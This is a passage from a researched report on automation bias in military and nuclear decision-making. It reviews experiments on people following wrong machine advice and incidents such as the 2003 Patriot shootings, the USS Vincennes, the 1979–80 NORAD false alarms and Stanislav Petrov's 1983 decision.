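Participants in the scenarios preferred to act. In the power plant scenario, 61 students chose whether to shut down a reactor. When the computer and the gauges disagreed, the students chose a shutdown about 68% of the time if only the computer recommended it and about 69% of the time if only the gauges indicated it. The preference was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radiation.

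Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a preference for doing something over doing nothing, since an aid's wrong instruction is usually to act. In a power plant, an unnecessary shutdown is the safer mistake, but launching nuclear weapons at a country that has not attacked would be catastrophic. The result doesn't show whether a president would lean toward acting or waiting, but it suggests that leaving "wait" off the list of options, as the aid in the invented case does, could affect the decision.

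### Why a more reliable aid can let more mistakes through

People learn from experience how far to trust an aid. If it has been right 500 times in a row, checking it again feels like wasted effort. A more reliable aid could therefore lead to more uncaught mistakes. As an invented example, suppose one aid makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 pieces of advice and its users catch 18, so two get through. A better aid makes only five mistakes in 1,000, but its users have almost stopped checking and catch one, so four get through.

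The life-support experiment supports part of this argument. Half of the 88 students saw the aid fail at the start of their session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail during the session. The students who saw the early failure took about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their trust in the aid, and even then they kept checking nearly everything.

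However, students did not accept wrong advice more often after a longer run of correct advice. Among those who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. The groups were small and the sessions lasted at most a couple of hours, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of years of reliable service.

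People follow automated advice less when it is often wrong. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots steered a simulated aircraft while a display warned them of other traffic. As the display gave more false alerts, they complied with it less and steered better. Complying less is sensible if the alerts are mostly worthless, but it could become algorithm aversion if people also ignore true alerts.

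A nuclear decision aid could lead some people to trust it too little and others to trust it too much. Officers who see frequent false alarms may learn to doubt the system, while a president who hears only alarms that have passed several checks may never have seen it fail.

### Does it matter whether the aid recommends an action?

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two displays in simulated flights where pilots met ice. According to Manzey and colleagues, one display showed whether ice had formed on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended a response.

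Both displays led to many more correct responses when they were accurate. When the displays were inaccurate, pilots who used them did worse than pilots who had no aid, mainly because they followed the display even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater with the display that recommended a response. Manzey and colleagues report a similar result from a 2007 experiment by Rovira and colleagues on military command decisions, in which wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended a single best choice.

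This suggests that a president's decision aid should report what is happening without recommending a strike. But Manzey's own experiment did not find the same difference. In it, 43% of students accepted a wrong diagnosis from an aid that only diagnosed the fault, 50% from an aid that also listed the repairs, and 36% from an aid that would carry out the repairs once they agreed. Only 14 students used each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. All three aids gave the same wrong diagnosis, which can mislead people whether or not a recommendation follows it.

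Students also checked advice less thoroughly when it was harder to verify. They opened about 98% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis was simple to verify, and about 91% when they had to test the system to be sure. The students whose aid would do the repairs for them were the most likely to skip those tests.

Reminding people to check automated advice did surprisingly little. Skitka ran another version of the flight simulation with 144 students, some of whom worked in pairs. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid nor telling students during training that they must verify its instructions made a difference. Explaining automation bias to them helped only partly. They followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. So a warning label on a president's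 screen would probably achieve little by itself.

### Medical experts and modern AI

The early experiments used simple programs and often tested students. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with estimates from an AI program trained to recognise the cells. The researchers did not plan the mistakes the program made.

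On average, the AI made the experts more accurate. To identify automation bias, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for a particular DNA test. In 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, an expert who had been right at first switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. In 29 cases, an expert who had been wrong switched to the correct side after seeing the AI's estimate.

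The 7% is a share of all judgments, including those for which the AI was right, so wrong advice must have changed correct judgments at a higher rate. But the experts never judged the images a second time without the AI, and some might have changed their minds anyway, since people often give different answers when they estimate the same thing twice.

The experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first estimate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. Confidence in an AI-assisted judgment is therefore not good evidence that the person has checked it.

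Older reviews of medical decision aids found effects of a similar size. Rosbach and colleagues cite one review in which wrong computer advice overturned a correct judgment in 6% to 11% of cases, and another in which wrong advice made an incorrect judgment 26% more likely. Automation bias therefore affects trained professionals too, but they usually keep a correct judgment when a computer disagrees.

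None of these experiments used a language model. The pathology program gave a number and marked the cells it had counted, whereas a language model can write a fluent argument for its advice. An argument could expose a bad assumption that a number would hide, but it could also make weak advice more persuasive. Rosbach and colleagues note that the humanlike style of chatbots can lead people to trust them too much, but did not test this.

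### Does time pressure make it worse?

The evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on automated advice when they are short of time. Half of the pathologists' judgments had a ten-second countdown. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. They did move closer to the AI's estimates under time pressure, and in the cases where it misled them, their average error grew from 19 to 28 percentage points. With only 19 cases in each group, that increase is suggestive at best.

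Tatasciore and Loft (2024) found a clearer effect of time pressure in an experiment where people accepted or rejected a computer's advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. People with 12 seconds to decide caught fewer of the computer's mistakes than people with 25 seconds. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*.

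Researchers disagree about what a 2022 experiment by Rieger and Manzey shows. Participants looked for dangerous items in X-rays of luggage, with either 4.5 or nine seconds for each image. Salatino and colleagues cite it as evidence that time pressure harms decisions, because participants accepted many wrong recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as a case of people relying less on an automated aid under time pressure. Both could be right, because time pressure made people perform worse with or without the aid, so their extra mistakes do not prove that they trusted it more.

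Salatino and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 Belgian military cadets and officers, who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a drone attack. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios with a clear military case and no risk to civilians, and in 60% of those that posed a moral dilemma. The researchers reported that neither time pressure nor AI advice affected how often participants attacked. However, this measure doesn't show how often they accepted wrong advice. If the AI sometimes wrongly recommended attacking and sometimes wrongly recommended holding back, participants could have followed it more often without changing the total number of attacks.

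A president with the seven minutes in Blair's timetable would have far longer for one decision than any of these participants, but would also have far more to check. He or she could not recalculate a casualty estimate or inspect satellite data in that time. Time pressure could therefore leave the president dependent on the aid even if it did not increase his or her trust in it.

### When following the aid makes sense

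Combining two reasonably good, independent estimates is usually wise, and it made the pathologists more accurate on average, so their reliance on the AI was not in itself a bias. Skitka's students were clearly wrong to follow the aid when it contradicted the gauges, because they knew the gauges were always right. It is harder to say how much trust is too much when people have no source they know to be right.

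Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to work it out. For a missile alarm, it says:

P(attack given an alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm if attack) ÷ P(alarm)

P(attack) is the prior probability, meaning the chance of an attack before the alarm sounded. P(alarm) includes both true and false alarms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks when there is no attack. In a calm period, the chance that an attack is under way at any one check might be one in a million. In 100 million checks, there would be 100 attacks, and the detector would catch 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so the chance of an attack after an alarm would be about 1%.

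In a severe crisis, the prior probability of an attack might be one in 1,000. Over 10 million checks, the detector would catch 9,900 of 10,000 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm from the same detector would now mean about a 91% chance of attack.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
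| 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | about 1,000 | about 91% |

An official who treats the calm-period alarm as almost certainly real is showing automation bias. This is an easy mistake because "the detector catches 99% of attacks" sounds like "99% of alarms are attacks". But an official who believes the crisis alarm is using the evidence properly, even if the alarm turns out to be false. A 1% chance of an attack may justify waking the president, though not launching a missile.

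The calculation also shows why the United States wants confirmation from two kinds of sensor. If a second detector with the same accuracy also gave an alarm in the calm period, the chance of attack would rise from about 1% to about 99%, provided the two detectors make mistakes independently. If the same faulty software processed both signals, the second alarm might barely raise the chance.

Nobody knows the prior probability of a nuclear attack, so two careful people could hear the same alarm and reach different conclusions without either being biased.

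### A strike option has no right answer to check

Radar or the passage of time will show whether a missile alarm is true. A recommendation to choose option B can't be checked this way, because it rests on a value judgment, such as the penalty for deaths in the earlier scoring example. Two presidents with the same information could reasonably choose different options, or choose to wait.

The recommendation also depends on how the adversary would respond to each choice. If the president ordered B and the adversary then surrendered, nobody would learn whether it would also have surrendered after A, or after no strike. There are also too few past cases to calculate how often the aid has been right, so the numbers used in Bayes' rule would be largely guesswork.

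Some parts of an option do have right answers that an official could check, such as whether a target still exists, whether the weapons are available, or whether a casualty estimate fits the number of people who live nearby. If the estimate for option B left out a city, accepting it would be the same kind of mistake as the pilots' response to the false fire warning. But if every figure were correct and the aid ranked B first because it gave little weight to deaths, no factual check would contradict the ranking.

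This limits how far the aviation results apply. They are good evidence that a president or an adviser might accept a false alarm or a wrong figure without checking it properly. They are much weaker evidence about whether a president would accept a ranking too readily, because the experiments counted errors against a correct answer, which a ranking may not have. Flight-planning suggestions, which a later section covers, are a closer comparison because several routes may be acceptable.

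A president would also find it harder to learn when to distrust the aid. The students in the life-support simulation became more careful after they saw a diagnosis fail. A president could see an aid get a fact wrong in an exercise but might never find out that it had ranked strikes poorly.

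## What happened when military crews trusted or overrode automated systems?

Real incidents are harder to interpret than experiments, where researchers choose when the automated aid fails. Investigators have to work out from recordings and memories what the machine displayed and whether the crew trusted it too much or too little. Four cases come up repeatedly in arguments about automation and war: the Patriot shootings of 2003, the USS Vincennes in 1988, the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983. The evidence only partly supports the lesson usually drawn from each.

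### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. Its operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends a coded query, called identification friend or foe, which equipment on friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 Hornet, killing three people. The system had classified one aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the crew of the battery that hit the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's identification equipment. In a statement quoted by Aerospace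 Daily & Defense Report, it said the battery's crew had fired "in perceived self-defense" and followed its procedures.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon panel, found that Patriot ran largely automatically and that its operators had learned in training to trust its software. The panel also blamed the identification system, which had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and the poor links between Patriot and other radars. A battery could be "very much alone", with little beyond its own screen to show its crew what was in the sky. The usual lesson, that people trusted the machine too much, covers only part of these findings. SpaceNews, for example, reported that the panel thought Patriot had too much autonomy.

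The board thought Patriot's settings did not suit the war in Iraq. Automatic operation makes sense when many missiles arrive at once and people are too slow to deal with each one. But Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With about 60 batteries operating, a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions. Even an error rate of one in a million would have produced several mistakes.

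In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since almost anything flying over Iraq was American or British. Patriot's assigned job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against missiles aimed at its radar. The crews fired at aircraft because the system had labelled them as missiles. An operator who remembered that Iraq had almost no planes in the air would still have had no reason to doubt that label.

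Trusting the software also had benefits. The board judged that eight of the nine engagements with ballistic missiles succeeded and that the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Crews that questioned every classification might have spared the two aircraft but let a missile through.

Patriot is therefore better evidence of over-reliance by an organisation than of automation bias in its operators. The military knew that the identification system was unreliable, yet it trained crews to trust the software and gave them little other information. It is harder to tell whether individual operators gave the display more weight than the available evidence justified, because the board's public summary does not describe what each operator saw or considered. The board also acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

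The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training, so telling crews to be more sceptical would not have been enough. A nuclear decision aid designed for a massive surprise attack could be similarly unsuited to a small or ambiguous alarm, however careful the president was.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and weapons. The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the airliner's flight second by second.

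The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. Intelligence had warned the crew of a possible attack that weekend and told them Iran had moved F-14 fighters to the airport. The local command's rules labelled every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner was a suspected threat before anyone had examined it.

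A sailor then aimed a device that reads aircraft identification signals at the airliner near the runway. He left it aimed at that spot for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The device picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague added that label to the large screen in front of the senior officers.

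Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, roughly half the time Blair's timetable gives a president. For much of that time he was directing the fight with the gunboats. One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and Rogers acknowledged him. The ship broadcast repeated warnings, but the airliner's pilots were probably not listening to the frequency it used. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but chose to wait.

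As the aircraft came within about 15 miles, another sailor began calling out that it was descending and gaining speed, although it was still climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the correct altitude. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" the people who reported it. Rogers fired when the aircraft was about ten miles away.

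The table compares the recorded data with the report that the ship sent to its superiors that day.

| | Recorded by Aegis around the launch | Reported by the ship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A code that civilian aircraft use | A military code linked to F-14s, and a wrong civilian code |

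This case is used to argue both for and against automation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which reports an experiment with military cadets, cites it as a case of algorithm aversion. The paper says that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output.

The official investigation does not support that description, because Aegis never made an identification for the crew to reject. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The system had correctly measured the airliner's altitude and speed and received its civilian code, but military aircraft can send such a code too.

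There is also no evidence that the crew distrusted the altitude readings. Some apparently did not look at them, and others misread or misremembered them. The facts still support a weaker version of the claim by Kahn and colleagues, because the crew's mistaken judgement prevailed over accurate data. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

The case is not a clear example of automation bias either. The crew trusted an electronic signal too readily, but the device had probably picked up a real signal that the sailor attributed to the wrong aircraft. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, wrote that once somebody had entered "F-14" into the system, it became a "positive, authoritative identification". A person's guess had reappeared on a screen, where it looked more certain than it was. A president could therefore mistake a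 person's guess for a program's finding, as well as mistaking a program's estimate for a general's, the danger described earlier.

Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor who reported the descent had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment". Several of his colleagues also remembered an altitude of around 7,800 feet, but the airliner passed through that altitude only as it fell, about half a minute after the missiles hit it. The pilots in the engine-fire study had similarly remembered warning signs that did not appear.

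The crew of the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, watched the same aircraft. One sailor concluded from its civilian code that it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. He said he told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not recall hearing it. Another crew member judged that the aircraft posed no threat to the ship and turned to other matters. The Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying straight at it, so its crew had less reason to suspect an attack.

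The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching during a battle and ignoring his warnings. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. The investigators found no negligence by the Navy and said Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a battle. The reviewers were American officers judging other American officers, and Iran had not supplied the flight recorder.

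After the findings leaked, Time ran the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*. But the men had poor displays. The system's altitude data was accurate, but the large screens could not show it in real time, so an officer had to look down at a small readout to learn whether an aircraft was climbing. Crowe wanted the large screens to show "ascending" or "descending". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

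### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American missile warning system produced several false alarms within a year. In November 1979, the accidentally loaded test scenario mentioned earlier caused computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, to indicate a mass missile attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the main remedy, which was a separate site for testing software.

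The false alarms of June 1980 are better documented. Hart and Goldwater investigated them for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. The duty officer nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines.

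The display cleared, then indicated missiles launched from Soviet territory. A little later the Pentagon's command post received a warning of submarine missiles. Within minutes, officers at every command post had decided that the data were false, for three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected no missiles.
- The numbers on the displays did not follow the pattern of a real attack.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

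The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. NORAD tested these lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of what they were sending.

Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. They reproduced the false warning, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

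The popular lesson is that people corrected the machine, and Hart and Goldwater largely agreed. They denied that the country had been "close to unleashing nuclear war" and stressed that trained people had to approve every action. GAO officials were less reassuring when they testified to Congress in 1985, saying that a 46-cent chip and lax testing had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." The two judgements are compatible because the false data had set nuclear forces in motion, but nobody was about to launch a missile.

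The officers also had advantages that a president would lack. Strategic Air Command received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD, so its staff could compare the two. They could also telephone colleagues looking at other screens. The chip produced implausible numbers, while the simulated attack of 1979 was presumably harder to dismiss on sight because its designers meant it to resemble a real one.

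The duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack, so their preparations were not simply a sign that he trusted the display. After the incidents, the command told duty officers to first compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data under most conditions. As with Patriot, the rules had determined how much people relied on the machine.

Procedures also continued after people knew the alarm was false. On 3 June, the duty officer at the Pentagon called a senior-level conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. A standard step in such a conference was to prepare the Pacific Command's airborne command post for takeoff. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

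Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" while the staff looked for the source of the bad data, and also worried that the same people might not have recognised a real attack that began with stray signals.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to assess the warning. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. Investigators concluded that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the heat of rockets.

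Petrov gave reasons for doubting the computer, although he is often credited with saving the world by trusting his instincts over it. He told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", but he also said that his training had taught him to expect a massive first strike, and he thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars had not reported any missiles, although they could not have seen them until several minutes after the satellites did.

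Petrov's background probably helped him doubt the alarm. He was an engineer who had worked on the warning system and only occasionally served as its duty officer, so he understood how it might fail. An officer who had only used the system might have found the alarm more convincing. Petrov's case supports having people who know a machine's weaknesses check it, but gives little reason to rely on the instincts of a leader who has never worked with it.

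Petrov later described his decision as about a 50-50 guess. His main argument could have been wrong, because an adversary might fire a few missiles first to destroy command posts, or launch a small attack by accident. If the five missiles had been real, people would now cite the same reasoning as an example of algorithm aversion.

It is also unclear whether a different report from Petrov would have led to a nuclear launch. He could not order one himself. According to the *Washington Post*, the system had already alerted the General Staff automatically because it had detected several launches. Senior officers and political leaders would still have had to decide, and they might have waited for radar data.

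In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither superpower would have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system, though Russia had an obvious interest in saying so. Bruce Blair thought the danger was much greater, because Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack in the autumn of 1983 and would have had only minutes to decide. It is unclear whether Petrov prevented a war or spared his superiors a frightening wait for the radar data.

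Petrov said his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. Much of the popular story is based on what he told journalists in the 1990s and later. The Vincennes tapes contradicted several honest witnesses within weeks of the event, and no comparable public record exists to test Petrov's memory.

### The limits of case evidence

The Patriot and Vincennes crews were all trained, yet the Patriot crews acted on wrong output from their system and the Vincennes crew overlooked correct output from theirs. Petrov and the American warning officers recognised false alarms under pressure. A policy that assumed people would always defer to the machine, or would always catch its mistakes, would therefore be unsafe.

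We cannot tell from these cases how often people accept a machine's mistakes. To estimate that for Patriot, we would need to divide the number of wrong classifications that crews acted on by the number they saw. The two shootings give us part of the first number. The second is unknown, because a crew that held fire on a mislabelled friendly aircraft might have had no reason to report the error.

When a crew relies on a machine and nothing happens, there is usually no record of it. If an officer accepts a wrong warning and the track disappears before anyone acts, there may be no inquiry. There will also be none when an officer accepts a correct warning without checking it, although the same habit could cause a disaster on another day. The famous cases drew attention because they ended in deaths or a dramatic escape, so they may be unlike the thousands of ordinary decisions that nobody studied.

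Records from the American warning system are incomplete. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, besides 3,703 routine ones. Only four alarms in those 18 months led to a conference at the next, more senior level, and none ever reached the final level, which would have included the president. These figures suggest that staff regularly resolved doubtful warnings. But before June 1980 nobody had recorded how often faulty equipment sent false data, and NORAD's spokesmen could only estimate that it happened two or three times a year.

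Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a case. If the aircraft approaching the Vincennes had been an F-14 on an attack run, people might have praised Rogers's decision as prudent, even though his crew had misread its altitude. To judge whether someone relied too much on a machine, investigators have to reconstruct what that person could have known at the time.

Early accounts can be badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first told the public Flight 655 had been diving outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor. Without the ship's tapes, researchers might have recorded the Vincennes as a case in which the machine showed a diving aircraft and the crew saw one too.

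Finally, no head of state made any of these decisions, and none of them involved choosing from a menu of options. The officers who caught the false alarms had trained on their systems and could look at some of the data themselves, so their successes may be a poor guide to what a president would notice.

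## Do soldiers and officials defer to AI advice, and would a head of state?

Unlike the military cases, experiments can measure how often people follow wrong advice. Several research teams have given cadets and members of the public AI advice in invented military situations and recorded whether they followed it. None tested a head of state, so any conclusion about leaders depends on how closely a leader's situation resembles the participants'.

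### Identifying aircraft with an AI's help

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden.

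In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave its own identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. They chose at random which adviser appeared and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected the chance of switching to depend on people's background in AI, so they gave each person a combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% at the lowest scores, rose to 25%, and fell to 16% at the highest. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

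Some participants who switched replaced a wrong answer with a right one, so switching is not the same as automation bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had little to lose by taking advice. The curve therefore shows who was most willing to take an AI's advice, but not who trusted it too much.

### West Point cadets and the public

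In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They compared them with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
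| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, less than half the public's 9.0%. Both figures include rounds in which the AI was right, so the rates when it was wrong were higher.

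The last row comes from a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. It included only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, about half the total, which roughly doubles the rates. For example, 20 mistakes in about 258 rounds is nearly 8%. The regression also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI. The margins of error run from 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and from 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

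The higher figures better measure how often people follow an AI that is wrong. Even these understate how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI suggested it and so had nothing to change. This probably affected the public more, since they got only 52% of their practice rounds right, compared with 77% for the cadets.

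The 45% is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion and conclude that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. However, the number of rounds in their calculation matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure probably includes many rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer, leaving no advice to reject. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

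### What made the cadets different?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and were better at recognising aircraft. A difference remained after the regression adjusted for both, so something else about the cadets probably mattered too. It could be their training, but West Point also selects its students, and only 45% of invited cadets completed the survey.

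The cadets switched more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told it was still being tested (4.6%). The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets matched their trust to the adviser's reliability.

The cadets gave more weight to the adviser described as well tested. That preference was reasonable, but the adviser was no more accurate than the other, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions. If officials told a president that a decision aid had passed extensive tests, the president would also have to take their word for it.

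### Why the cadets' results may not apply to a real system

The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it three years later, after chatbots had become common, so timing could explain part of the difference between the groups. Kahn and colleagues argue, perhaps rightly, that a newer public sample would give similar results because the average person still knows little about AI.

The experiment also could not measure omission errors, such as overlooking a real attack because a warning system missed it, because participants always answered before hearing from the adviser.

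Giving an answer before seeing the AI's advice may also have reduced commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, because people often like to stick with what they have said. A president, by contrast, would probably hear the AI's recommendation before forming a view.

The stakes for the cadets were very low. The survey took about 12 minutes, and they earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing it, whether or not their answers were right.

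Finally, the AI was wrong in about half of the rounds, and participants could see its mistakes in the easier ones. No military would knowingly use such a poor system. As with the students in the life-support simulation, seeing mistakes may have kept the cadets alert. They might have followed wrong advice more often if the aid had been right for years.

### Advice about whom to kill

Choosing between strikes involves weighing some lives against others, so it lacks the single correct answer that identifying an aircraft has. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested a choice of this kind with 62 American military cadets. For three months the cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

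The cadets then considered a war in which they had five options for saving soldiers or civilians. The options ranged from losing all the soldiers and no civilians, with about six million deaths, to losing all the civilians and no soldiers, with about four million deaths. The three in between divided the deaths between the two groups.

Each cadet first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and the cadet chose again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, and the cadet chose a third time.

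After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their choice. The rate was almost the same with the robot (20 of 41) as with the person (10 of 21). After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 ended up with their original choice.

Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers just because they reconsidered. That can't be the whole explanation, because every cadet who changed their answer after the second recommendation moved towards saving civilians, as the adviser had just suggested.

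This isn't strictly automation bias, since the dilemma has no right answer and nobody can say how much weight the advice deserved. Cadets might also have been persuaded by the argument for minimising total deaths, whoever made it. Fewer than one in ten explained their choice as just following the adviser.

The experiment is still closer to the president's choice than the aircraft test is. In the invented case, the aid put option B first because of the weight somebody had given to deaths. Tossell's results suggest that many people will change their answer to such a question when an adviser stresses one value, and change it back when the adviser stresses another. A briefing that described B as "the option that ends the war with the fewest deaths" could influence a president even if every number in it were correct.

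In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants judged whether images showed enemy fighters or civilians, received a robot's opinion, and decided whether to kill. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identifications. The researchers had made it disagree at random, so its disagreement contained no information about the target, but participants who took its opinion for honest advice could reasonably have given it some weight.

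Holbrook and colleagues also found that a robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen. In a second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one. A president's decision aid could be persuasive without looking human.

Surveys of attitudes suggest more caution. According to Kahn and colleagues, research by Paul Lushenko found that some military participants trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about when to use it and how to supervise it. The research included a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which people judged descriptions that differed in several ways at once so that researchers could work out which features mattered to them. People who support strict limits in a survey might still accept a recommendation when it is on the screen in front of them.

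### Do people defer to machines or to advice?

In Tossell's experiment, the robot and human advisers were about equally persuasive, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction.

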